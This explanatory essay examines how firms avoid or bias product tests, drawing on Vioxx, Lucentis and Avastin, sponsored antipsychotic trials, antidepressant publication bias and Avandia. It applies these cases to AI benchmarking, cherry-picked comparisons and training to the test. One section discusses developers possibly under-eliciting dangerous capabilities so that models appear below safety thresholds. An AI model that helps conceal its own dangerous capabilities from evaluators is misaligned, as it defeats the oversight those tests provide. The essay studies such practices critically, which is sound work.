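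In 1997 Garret FitzGerald of the University of Pennsylvania found in a Merck-funded study that Vioxx interfered with a hormone that thins the blood and relaxes blood vessels. Prospect reports that Merck followed up on the finding without him, and that both Merck and a competitor turned him down when he suggested they examine the risk.

The trials that Merck submitted for approval could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk of cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes. They covered about 5,000 patients, but only 371 had taken the 12.5 mg dose for a year or more, and 381 the 25 mg dose. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted 12 cardiovascular events among 1,631 patients on Vioxx and one among 412 on a placebo. The rate was three times as high on Vioxx, but with so few events, the difference could have been due to chance. If the drug had no effect and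 both groups were followed for equally long, the placebo group would still have at most one of the 13 events about 23% of the time. The reviewer wrote that answering the question would take a larger database, but the FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 without one.

### The VIGOR result

Merck had already started a larger trial, called VIGOR, to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. It randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the approved dose for osteoarthritis, and followed them for a median of nine months. The trial excluded patients who needed aspirin for their hearts and others at high cardiovascular risk (Berman, 2021, *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*).

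The results came in March 2000. Compared with naproxen, Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but heart attacks were about five times as common. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist who testified at the Senate hearing, calculated that if 1,000 such patients were treated for a year, Vioxx would prevent 24 stomach events, about eight of them serious, but there would be six more heart attacks than on naproxen.

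VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favored the second explanation, but naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to account for the whole difference. An FDA reviewer pointed out that no placebo-controlled trial supported the idea that naproxen protected the heart. In Merck's favor, naproxen taken twice a day reduces clotting much as aspirin does, and the company found no difference in cardiovascular events between Vioxx and placebo in two trials of patients with memory impairment or Alzheimer's disease.

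Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, made this case to the board in April 2000. Green writes in *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising and Pharmaceutical Ethics* that the directors accepted it as a reasonable explanation. They could instead have treated it as a hypothesis to test.

### The heart trial that Merck planned and dropped

Saunders Lawyers' *Recall Timeline* reports that Merck executives rejected a study of Vioxx's cardiovascular risks in May 2000 and noted that "the implied message is not favorable." If the quotation is accurate, it is the most direct evidence of a commercial motive in the Vioxx case, but it comes from a law firm's summary and so deserves less weight than the testimony and documents in the Senate record. The quotation also suggests a motive slightly different from fear of a bad result. Doctors who hear that a company is running a large heart trial may conclude that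 the company is worried, whatever the trial finds.

Merck's public reasons were ethical and scientific. Gilmartin told the Senate Finance Committee that leaving arthritis patients on a placebo for a long time would have been neither ethical nor practical. Green also thinks that ethical rules enforced by the FDA prevented the most straightforward trial, a large comparison of Vioxx with placebo, because participants would have faced a risk with no matching benefit.

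That objection doesn't cover every design. Merck could give Vioxx to people who were not in pain but might benefit in another way, and it was already doing so in the Alzheimer's trials. The cardiologist Eric Topol and two colleagues publicly called for a dedicated heart trial in 2001. In *Failing the Public Health* (2004), Topol argued that such a trial would also have been attractive for its potential benefit to patients, and that the FDA could have required it. (Congress gave the agency an explicit power to order safety trials of drugs already on sale only in 2007.)

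By early 2002 Merck was preparing a heart trial. California Healthline's *New Documents Raise Questions About Merck's Knowledge of Vioxx Risk*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, describes a plan to enroll 20,000 patients with acute coronary syndrome, chest pain caused by heart disease. Merck had written a 70-page protocol, contacted outside researchers to oversee the trial and approached another company to supply anti-ulcer medicine. In mid-March, days before the researchers planned to send the protocol to the FDA, executives stopped the work. Merck's briefing for the agency, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), also lists a cardiovascular outcomes study with a protocol from 2002.

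At the time, Merck and the FDA were finishing a long dispute over what the Vioxx label should say about the heart. Merck said that the talks had no bearing on its decision. It said that the patients were at high risk and that it had doubted whether this was the right study to give a definitive answer. Giving heart patients a drug that may cause heart attacks raises a real ethical problem, but such patients were already taking Vioxx without the monitoring that a trial provides. Psaty cited a study in which 42% of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease.

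### How a colon-polyp trial exposed the risk

Merck chose instead to combine the cardiovascular results of three large placebo-controlled trials that it was running or planning for other purposes. One of them, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx could stop colon polyps from coming back. About 2,600 people who had had polyps took either 25 mg of Vioxx or a placebo each day, and Merck planned to follow them for three years. Like VIGOR, the trial excluded people with a history of cardiovascular disease.

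On September 23, 2004, about eight weeks before the trial was due to end, its outside safety monitors called Merck. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) reports that 3.5% of the Vioxx group had suffered a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of the placebo group. KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* gives the counts as 45 of 1,287 patients and 25 of 1,299. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because nobody in the trial was assigned to take it. A week after the call, Merck announced that it was withdrawing Vioxx.

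That is about 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. David Graham, an FDA scientist, used the VIGOR and APPROVe results to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death in the United States. Gilmartin called such estimates speculation. A 2026 paper, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, applies the APPROVe rate to more than 80 million users and suggests a possible 1.3 million extra events worldwide. That figure is probably much too high, because it assumes every user had the same added risk as patients who took the drug daily for up to three years.

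A dedicated trial might have given the answer sooner, though Gilmartin argued that Merck got it in about the shortest possible time, since APPROVe had begun in February 2000, a month before the VIGOR results. The 2002 trial was due to produce data by March 2004, only six months before the withdrawal. A trial started in 2000 might have saved much more time, especially if it had enrolled heart patients, because they have more heart attacks and a difference would show up faster. The gain is uncertain because results for the two groups in APPROVe did not diverge until after 18 months, so a short trial could have missed the effect. In VIGOR, however, which used twice the dose, Karha and Topol saw the results begin to diverge within 30 days.

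### Was the motive commercial?

Merck had a lot to lose, since Vioxx sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003 and the company had spent $160 million in a single year advertising it directly to consumers. Prospect also quotes Scolnick complaining about a different Vioxx trial, designed by a group affiliated with the marketing team. He feared that this "intellectually redundant" study would endanger "the labelling we had wanted." So at least one senior executive considered how unnecessary data could affect the label, although he also had a fair scientific objection to the trial.

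Merck has always denied acting improperly. In a letter to a medical journal, *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006), its spokesman called any such suggestion "simply false." The board commissioned the lawyer John Martin to investigate, and after 20 months Merck announced his finding that senior management had acted with integrity. According to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*, Martin saw "no basis" for the claim that executives knowingly put patients at risk to protect profits, but he criticized their "poor judgment." A securities lawyer told the Los Angeles Times, in *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, that nobody should be surprised by such a conclusion from a company's own counsel.

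Martin may be right that Merck's scientists sincerely believed the naproxen explanation. Green allows for this but thinks sincerity is too low a standard for a drug company, which should rely on good data. Public evidence also shows that Merck considered a heart trial and dropped it. Executives who were confident that Vioxx was safe should have expected the trial to clear it, and a clean result would have been very valuable to them. They may have thought the trial too slow, too expensive or too alarming to doctors, or they may have been less confident than they said. The public evidence doesn't show which reason was decisive.

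### Lucentis and Avastin

A company can also avoid learning how its product compares with a cheaper one. At the Vioxx hearing, Senator Max Baucus asked whether the government should set up independent comparisons of drugs. Gilmartin answered that competition already pushes companies to compare their drugs with others, and cited a cholesterol drug whose label included a comparison with a competitor. This argument is weakest when the same company sells both products.

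The US company Genentech was in that position. Its drug Lucentis (ranibizumab), which the FDA approved in 2006, treats wet age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. Genentech also made a closely related cancer drug, Avastin (bevacizumab). Eye doctors had found that they could divide a vial of Avastin into small doses and inject those instead of Lucentis. A dose of Lucentis cost about $2,000 and a dose of Avastin about $50.

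Doctors and insurers wanted to know whether the cheap drug worked as well. The National Eye Institute, a US government agency, paid for CATT, a trial that compared the two drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,208 patients to one of the drugs, given either every month or only when the eye showed signs of active disease. They measured how many more letters patients could read on an eye chart after a year, and decided in advance to count the drugs as equivalent if the gains differed by fewer than five letters.

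With monthly treatment, patients on Lucentis could read an average of 8.5 more letters on an eye chart, and patients on Avastin could read 8.0 more. With treatment as needed, the gains were 6.8 and 5.9. A year of monthly injections cost about $24,000 for Lucentis and $600 for Avastin. During the year, 24% of Avastin patients had a serious medical problem, compared with 19% of Lucentis patients. Most of the excess was in conditions that earlier studies had not linked to drugs of this kind, so it may have been due to chance or to differences between the patients.

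Genentech had little to gain from a trial comparing Avastin with Lucentis. If Avastin did as well, the company would lose sales of Lucentis, which cost 40 times as much. If Lucentis did better, the company would keep a market it already mostly had. Genentech therefore had a strong commercial reason not to run the trial, but that isn't evidence that it declined for that reason. It had already shown in trials that Lucentis worked, and no rule required it to test Avastin for an unapproved use.

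### AI products sold without the test that their claims called for

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer." In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's final order, issued in February 2025, bars the company from claiming that the service performs like a human professional unless it has evidence.

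DoNotPay could have run an ordinary test in which its chatbot and several lawyers did the same tasks, and other lawyers graded the work without knowing who had done it. US law requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so the lack of evidence was enough, and the FTC did not need to show why the company hadn't run the test. We can't tell from the case whether DoNotPay feared the result or was a small company in a hurry that never thought of making the comparison.

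AI medical devices raise the same problem on a larger scale. In 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that they found no published clinical validation, meaning a test on data from real patients, for 226 (43%) of 521 devices that the FDA had authorized. Some manufacturers may have tested their devices but not published the results, which is a different kind of avoidance.

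A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* by Lee and colleagues found that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorized by November 2024 accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorization. Devices without clinical validation were recalled more often. This fits the idea that testing would have caught some of the faults, but doesn't prove it. The type of manufacturer also matters, since publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. More people have a chance to notice a fault in a widely used device from a large company.

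Many studies are missing because the approval process doesn't require them. Most AI medical devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which it can often do without a new study in patients. A manufacturer that does only what the regulator requires might be afraid of what further studies would show, but it might also be saving money.

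### When a missing study counts as avoidance

The case that a firm avoided a study is good if it meets four conditions. The test must have been feasible, and the question obvious enough that a competent firm would have asked it. Records should show that the firm considered the study and did not just overlook it. The firm should also have had a commercial reason not to run it. This last condition is the easiest to meet, and so the least informative, because almost any firm could lose sales from a bad result.

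| | Feasible test | Obvious question | Record that the firm considered it | Commercial reason to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vioxx and the heart** | Yes, though some designs were unethical | Yes, at the latest after VIGOR | Yes, a 70-page protocol | Strong |
| **Lucentis against Avastin** | Yes, a public agency did it | Yes, doctors were already using both | None cited here | Very strong |
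| **DoNotPay against lawyers** | Yes, and fairly cheap | Yes, the advertising raised it | None in the FTC's main allegations | Plausible |
| **AI medical devices** | Usually | Yes | Varies by firm and mostly private | Varies |

Even a case that meets all four conditions can have an innocent explanation, so the firm's stated reason needs checking too. Merck's ethical objection was sound for arthritis patients on a placebo, but it did not explain why the company dropped a trial it had designed for a different group of patients.

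The record is the hardest condition to meet for AI developers because their internal discussions are mostly private. But a developer can unintentionally create a record by publishing a safety test result for one model and omitting that test for the next. The earlier result shows that the developer knew about the test and could run it. An outsider can then ask what changed, and whether the developer had reason to expect a worse score.

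## Tests designed so that they are unlikely to disappoint

A developer can also publish a true test result that tells buyers very little, by choosing a test that a poor product would probably pass. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much such a choice can sway an audience, even one that knows how the test was chosen. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report everything to the judge. The same calculation applies to a seller choosing how to test a product.

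Suppose 30 of every 100 products are good, and neither the seller nor the buyers know which. Buyers will purchase a product only if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. Without a test, the seller sells nothing. With a perfect test, the seller sells the 30 good products. But the seller can choose an easier test that passes every good product and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Then 60 products pass, half of them good, and the seller sells all 60.

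| Test | Products sold | Good products among them | Correct decisions by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 of 100 |
| Perfect | 30 | 30 | 100 of 100 |
| Passes all good products and 3 in 7 bad ones | 60 | 30 | 70 of 100 |

The seller sells twice as much as with the perfect test, and buyers make as many mistakes as they would with no test. But if the test passed half of the bad products, only 46% of the products that passed would be good, and nobody would buy them.

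Buyers get a better test if they are harder to please. Suppose 30 of a seller's 100 products are good, and buyers insist on a 75% chance that a product is good. The test that sells the most products then passes all 30 good ones and only 10 of the 70 bad ones. Inflated expectations discourage testing here too, since buyers who already believe that 70% of products are good will buy without a test if a 70% chance is enough for them.

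The incentive to choose an easy test also depends on how buyers respond to the result. In the earlier worked example, the price rose by one for each point of expected quality, so an easy test and a hard one would bring in the same average revenue. Developers benefit from easy tests when the decision is yes or no, as when a customer has a minimum standard or a regulator sets a threshold.

Requiring sellers to publish their results doesn't solve this problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the seller reports every result truthfully, and they show that the outcome is the same if the seller can stay silent but can't lie, as long as buyers know which test it ran. They give registered drug trials as a close real-world example, because researchers must record the design before they enroll anyone. Buyers of AI models often know less about how a test was designed. If they mistake an easy test for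 a perfect one, the seller can pass all 100 products and sell them all.

### Antipsychotics that beat one another

The best-known evidence that sponsored tests tend to favor the sponsor comes from trials of schizophrenia drugs. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed randomized trials that compared the newer antipsychotics with each other. It found 42 reports, 33 of them with drug company support, and had 30 abstracts to rate. Two physicians read the abstracts with the drug names and doses masked, without knowing who had paid for the trials, and judged which drug did better. They chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30.

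Some of these results contradict each other. Eli Lilly sponsored five trials of its drug olanzapine against risperidone, and olanzapine won all five. Janssen, which made risperidone, sponsored four, and risperidone won three. At least some of these trials must have given a misleading impression of which drug was better for patients in general.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports, looking for features that could have helped the sponsor. They stressed that most were subtle and that they couldn't prove any had changed a result. Several of these features have close parallels in AI testing.

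### Design choices that help a product pass

A product looks better when it is compared with a weak rival. *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* examined 453 trials of cancer drugs in China and found that 60 (13%) gave the comparison group an inferior treatment, usually one that the relevant guideline did not recommend. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* cites an estimate that about 17% of the trials behind FDA approvals from 2013 to 2018 had this flaw. An AI developer can get the same advantage by comparing its best model with a rival's cheaper or older one. Moonshot did not do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, since its coding comparison included a Claude model that scored higher.

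**Dose or prompt.** By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4–8 mg a day and that higher doses caused more side effects. Its manufacturer tested it at 2–6 mg, while competitors consistently tested it at higher doses, in some trials up to 12 mg. Trials comparing other drugs with olanzapine often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg.

In AI tests, the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts are the equivalent of a dose. In February 2025 the US developer xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a mathematics exam. TechCrunch reported that Grok's scores came from taking the most common answer in 64 attempts at each question, and that the chart left out the OpenAI model's score under the same procedure. The OpenAI model did better when each model had one attempt.

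A test's length can affect its result. Doctors have to raise the dose of some antipsychotics slowly, so a rival drug may be below full strength for much of a short trial. A short trial can also miss harms that take time to appear. In Merck's colon-polyp trial, the heart risk showed only after 18 months. GPT-6 Astra needed more than a day for at least half of its runs on Zero Energy, so a tester who stopped each run after 24 hours would have recorded those runs as failures.

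*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) covers 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug. Patients take statins to avoid heart attacks and strokes, but 189 of the trials measured only stand-ins such as cholesterol levels. AI developers often use exam questions as a stand-in for work. A high score on biology questions doesn't show that a model can guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure or do a biologist's job.

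A small test is likely to miss a rare event. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 attempts, the chance falls below 1%. Small samples are not typical of drug company trials, however. The independent trials that Heres and colleagues found had only 9 to 113 patients per group, and the company trials often had better methods.

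Heres and colleagues question whether it is appropriate to compare weight gain between a drug known to cause little of it and one known to cause a lot. The sponsor of such a trial knows the result before it starts. Similarly, an AI developer runs little risk of a disappointing result by using a benchmark that every leading model passes.

Sponsors can also lower the pass mark. A noninferiority trial aims to show that a drug is not much worse than its rival, and the sponsor chooses how much worse is acceptable. In some antipsychotic trials, a drug could pass with little more than 60% of its rival's effect. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and Rosso, 2015) found that 55 of 57 industry-funded trials designed to show noninferiority or equivalence got the result the sponsor wanted. But *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes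 of Randomized Noninferiority Trials* (Gyawali, Tessema and colleagues, 2019), which examined 23 noninferiority trials of cancer drugs, found that industry funding was associated with a poorly justified design but not with more success. An AI developer has the same freedom when it calls a model "comparable" to the leading ones without saying how large a gap it would accept.

**Comparison with the firm's own products.** *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* examined 577 trials involving 15 large drug companies. In 67% of them, all the treatments belonged to one company. That figure includes trials against a placebo, where it means little, but the share was still 47% in trials against a different active treatment. OpenAI's charts for its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025 likewise compared them only with older OpenAI models. Such charts help existing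 customers decide whether to upgrade, but they can't show that a rival's model is better.

### How much of the sponsor's advantage comes from design?

Later reviews confirm that sponsors' products tend to do well. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical research organization Cochrane, combined evidence from 75 papers. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report favorable results on how well a product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. They did as well as other studies on standard checks of quality, and better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers unaware of who gets which treatment). Those checks mostly cover whether researchers carried out a trial properly, so they can miss a trial built around a question likely to favor the sponsor's product.

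A high success rate has innocent explanations too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) favored the sponsor's product. Companies try to spend their money on drugs that work, and trials of drugs that work may get more citations.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, but in one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective relative to the other treatments in the trial when its maker was involved.

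Measured differences in trial design (dose, length, enrollment and patients) explained only about 4% of that gap. Companies not publishing unfavorable trials seemed to explain most of it, perhaps 50% to 90%, though these estimates are rough. The data left out some design features, such as how closely doctors monitored patients. The method also can't capture the effect of which competing drug a sponsor chooses, because it compares only trials of the same drugs. Oostrom found separately that sponsors do pick weaker competitors.

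The antipsychotic findings also look weaker in later work. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants and used the same main measure, a standard symptom score, wherever it could. Sponsorship had no significant effect except in trials of clozapine against risperidone. Olanzapine beat aripiprazole in two trials that aripiprazole's maker paid for. The researchers suggest that companies had highlighted favorable findings in their abstracts, which Heres and colleagues had rated.

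A buyer has the most reason to be suspicious of which rival a sponsor chose and which results it emphasized. A plain comparison on a measure everyone agreed on beforehand is harder to bias.

### Uneven elicitation

Unlike drug companies, AI developers can change how capable their product appears in a test without changing the product, by putting more or less work into elicitation, the prompts and tools used to draw out a model's abilities. Customers want to know the best a model can do at programming, so developers have good reason to spend weeks on elicitation for a coding benchmark. But a low score on a test of hacking or biological weapons lets a developer say that its model is below a danger threshold. If the developer puts little effort into that test, both scores can accurately record what happened, yet together they make the model look more useful and less dangerous than it is.

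The way a test is run can greatly change the score. In 2024 Google's security researchers retested GPT-4 Turbo on a set of hacking tasks that Meta had published. With better tools and repeated attempts, they raised the best score on one type of task from 0.05 to 1.00. Meta had built the test for models in general, including its competitors', so the difference doesn't mean that Meta wanted a low score.

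Evidence that developers do this with their own models is thinner. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were underestimating dangerous capabilities through weak elicitation, and that they published too little for outsiders to tell by how much. In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high LMArena ranking that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower. Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but a casual reader could easily have missed it.

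There are counterexamples. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned one of them to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Moonshot also made more than a minimal effort in its in-house hacking test, which included hints and repeated attempts.

These cases come from different companies, so they don't show that any one developer tries harder on the benchmarks it advertises. To show that, an investigator would need to compare the staff time, computing power and number of attempts a developer devotes to each kind of test. Even then, the finding would fit a fear of looking dangerous better than a fear of looking weak, because a developer worried about looking weak would also try hard on the hacking test, or not run it.

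### Training to the test

Even when an independent tester chooses the test, developers can get a flattering result if they know in advance what the test will measure. *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), by Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard, models this problem.

Suppose users care equally about ten skills, but the tester can measure only six and may not even know that the other four exist. If the tester publishes its list, a developer with a limited training budget will work on those six and neglect the rest, one of which might be a kind of safety. This happens even if no test questions leak. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tests can rule out this neglect when the tester's knowledge is incomplete, because an unmeasured skill might always matter enough to change which model is best.

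Their remedy is to keep the tests private and draw one at random after the developer has built its model. The developer then does best by training for every skill that it thinks might come up. The loss to users is at most

4*B* · TV(μ, π)

where *B* is the largest difference in score that two models can have on one task. TV(μ, π) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the developer's expectations about the test, π, are from what matters to users, μ. If the developer thinks all ten skills are equally likely to come up, π equals μ and users lose nothing. If it knows that the tester can measure only six, it goes back to training for those six. The remedy therefore works best when a well-informed developer overestimates the tester.

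A single random task gives a noisy score. Using *k* tasks makes the score more reliable, but it also shows the developer more of what the tester knows. After *t* rounds, the upper limit on the loss is

4*B* · *kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

where *N* is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and 16 revealed each round, the limit reaches half of its maximum after 25 rounds. With four per round, that takes 100. The tester can counter this by looking for skills it has missed, for example through user complaints, and adding tests for them. In simulations based on exam questions, the loss kept growing without such corrections but peaked and then fell with them. The worst combination was to publish every task and rarely update them, which the researchers say is how many benchmarks work by default.

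*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, a tester, a regulator, investors and 51 groups of customers. Private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation is meant to suggest hypotheses, so it doesn't show how often private tests would widen the gap in a real market.

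In Truong and colleagues' model, the developer always wants a high score. Secret tasks would therefore do little about a developer that wants a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because keeping the tasks secret doesn't make anyone try harder to bring those capabilities out. A developer that picks its own safety tests also knows every task beforehand, which random private tests are meant to prevent.

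### Cost, comparability and speed

Narrow tests often have ordinary advantages. Oostrom cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage drug trial, and researchers can measure a drug's effect on cholesterol years before they could count enough heart attacks to judge it. An old AI benchmark lets a developer compare a new model with dozens of earlier ones, while a new, harder benchmark has no past results. Launch dates can also limit the time available for testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days for some safety tests that once took months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

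If firms design tests to save time or money, the tests should be cruder whether or not the cruder design favors the firm. The risperidone doses don't fit this pattern. Competitors consistently chose higher doses than the manufacturer did, although a high dose of a rival's drug doesn't save time or make a trial easier to compare with others. Some competitors may have just followed the dose range on the package.

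The same reasoning suggests what to look for in AI.

| Choice | Ordinary reason | Evidence against that reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing only with the firm's own older models | Rivals' models are hard to set up fairly | The developer tested them internally or compares with them whenever it is ahead |
| Using an old, easy benchmark | Comparison with earlier models | The developer drops equally old benchmarks on which it does badly |
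| Giving a model little time or few attempts | Cost or a launch date | The developer allows far more on benchmarks it advertises |
| Using exam questions instead of realistic work | Speed | The developer already has results from realistic work |

The most telling evidence would be a record of when the developer chose the test. Cost or convenience is a believable reason if it chose before seeing any scores, but much less believable if it switched to an easier test after a poor trial run. Outsiders can also repeat the test with settings that the rival recommends, much as Heres and colleagues proposed asking a competitor to suggest the dose for its own drug. If the ranking stays the same, the original design did little harm, whatever the developer's motive.

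## Publishing favourable results and withholding the rest

A developer can run fair, well-designed tests and still mislead its customers by publishing only the results it likes. Suppose it compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and each model wins ten. If the developer announces only its ten wins, every number in the announcement is correct, and anyone who repeats those tests will confirm it. Readers will still believe that the developer's model is much better.

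*Publication bias* is the distortion of evidence caused by publishing favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem" in 1979, and *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes his worst case, in which every published finding is due to chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. If 100 teams test a drug that does nothing, about five will find a significant effect by luck. If only those five publish, the journals will contain five honest reports of an effect that doesn't exist.

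A reader who knew about the other 95 would not be fooled. Similarly, buyers can treat a missing score as bad news only if they know about the test.

### The missing antidepressant trials

To measure publication bias, researchers need a list of all the studies, including the unpublished ones. The FDA has such a list for new drugs. A company seeking approval must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application and specify in advance how it will measure and analyze the results. It must later report those results and hand over the raw data. These rules make it hard to drop a disappointing trial from the application, or to switch to a measure on which the drug did better.

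*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published. The records covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers used copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests for the eight older drugs, and reviews from the agency's website for the other four.

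The team then looked for a journal article about each trial. They searched databases and reference lists, contacted the drug's manufacturer, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline for replying. If they found no article, they counted the trial as unpublished.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Not published |
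|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable (12 trials) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24 trials) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive.

Eleven of those articles reported success in trials that the FDA had not judged successful. In each of these trials, the drug had shown no significant advantage on the main measure in the company's own plan. Two articles gave that result less prominence than a more favourable one, and nine left it out.

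Turner and colleagues also calculated how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefits. They measured the effect as the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. In the FDA's data, the effect was 0.37 in the published trials, 0.15 in the unpublished ones, and 0.31 across all the trials. Journal readers would therefore have overestimated the effect by about a fifth even if every article had repeated the FDA's figures exactly. In the articles, the effect was 0.41, because some also reported their own trials selectively. Overall, the journals exaggerated the effect by 32%, with a range of 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

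All 12 drugs beat placebo when the team combined the FDA's data, so the drugs worked, though not as well as the journals reported.

The study could not establish whether companies withheld the negative trials or journals rejected them. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so size doesn't explain the difference. The count of missing trials is slightly too high because the team ignored articles that covered several trials.

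In a related case, US prosecutors did blame a company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline helped prepare and distribute a journal article on the antidepressant Paxil. The article presented a trial in patients under 18 as a success, although the trial had failed to show that the drug worked. Prosecutors also alleged that the company did not release data from two other failed trials in young patients. In 2012 the company agreed to plead guilty to misbranding the drug.

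### Newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The agency had judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) appeared as negative, up from about one in ten for the older drugs.

Six of the other negative trials were never published, and the last two appeared in a single article with a positive conclusion. The article pooled the two trials and highlighted an analysis that departed from the original plan in how it handled patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials using the planned analysis, the effect was 0.10 and not statistically significant.

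Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone. The FDA saw two positive trials and five negative ones, but only the two positive ones appeared in journals. Vilazodone's effect was 0.28 in the journals, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's data. But for the two newest drugs, all five negative trials were published as negative. Journals were therefore willing to print such results, at least by then, so their preferences probably don't fully explain why some negative trials never appear.

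Across the four drugs, the journals overstated the effect by 0.05, half as much as for the older drugs. The gap disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. By then, companies had to register their trials publicly, which probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity may have had the same effect.

### Avandia and Actos

Comparing journals with FDA records shows which results went unpublished, but learning why usually requires internal documents. Some exist for Avandia (rosiglitazone), a diabetes drug that reached the US market in 1999. Its maker, SmithKline Beecham, soon became part of GSK. Avandia competed with Actos (pioglitazone), a drug of the same class. Both lower blood sugar, but they also change levels of cholesterol and other fats in the blood. Doctors watch these levels closely because people with diabetes have a high risk of heart disease.

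In 1999 the company ran a small trial called Study 175 to see how Actos affected these fats. The patients took either Actos or a placebo. According to a New York Times article reprinted in the Deccan Herald, the researchers took their measurements in the same way as in earlier Avandia trials so that the company could compare the two drugs, and Avandia did worse.

The US Senate Finance Committee began investigating Avandia in May 2007, when a medical journal linked the drug to heart attacks. Its staff reviewed more than 250,000 pages, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2010) report. In July 2010 the committee's leaders, Max Baucus and Charles Grassley, sent the FDA some of GSK's internal emails. In an email dated October 2000 by the Senate Finance Committee (2010) letter, an executive wrote that the company had done Study 175 "way under the radar" and that "we lost" on two blood fats.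 Senior management had asked that the data "should not see the light of day" outside GSK.

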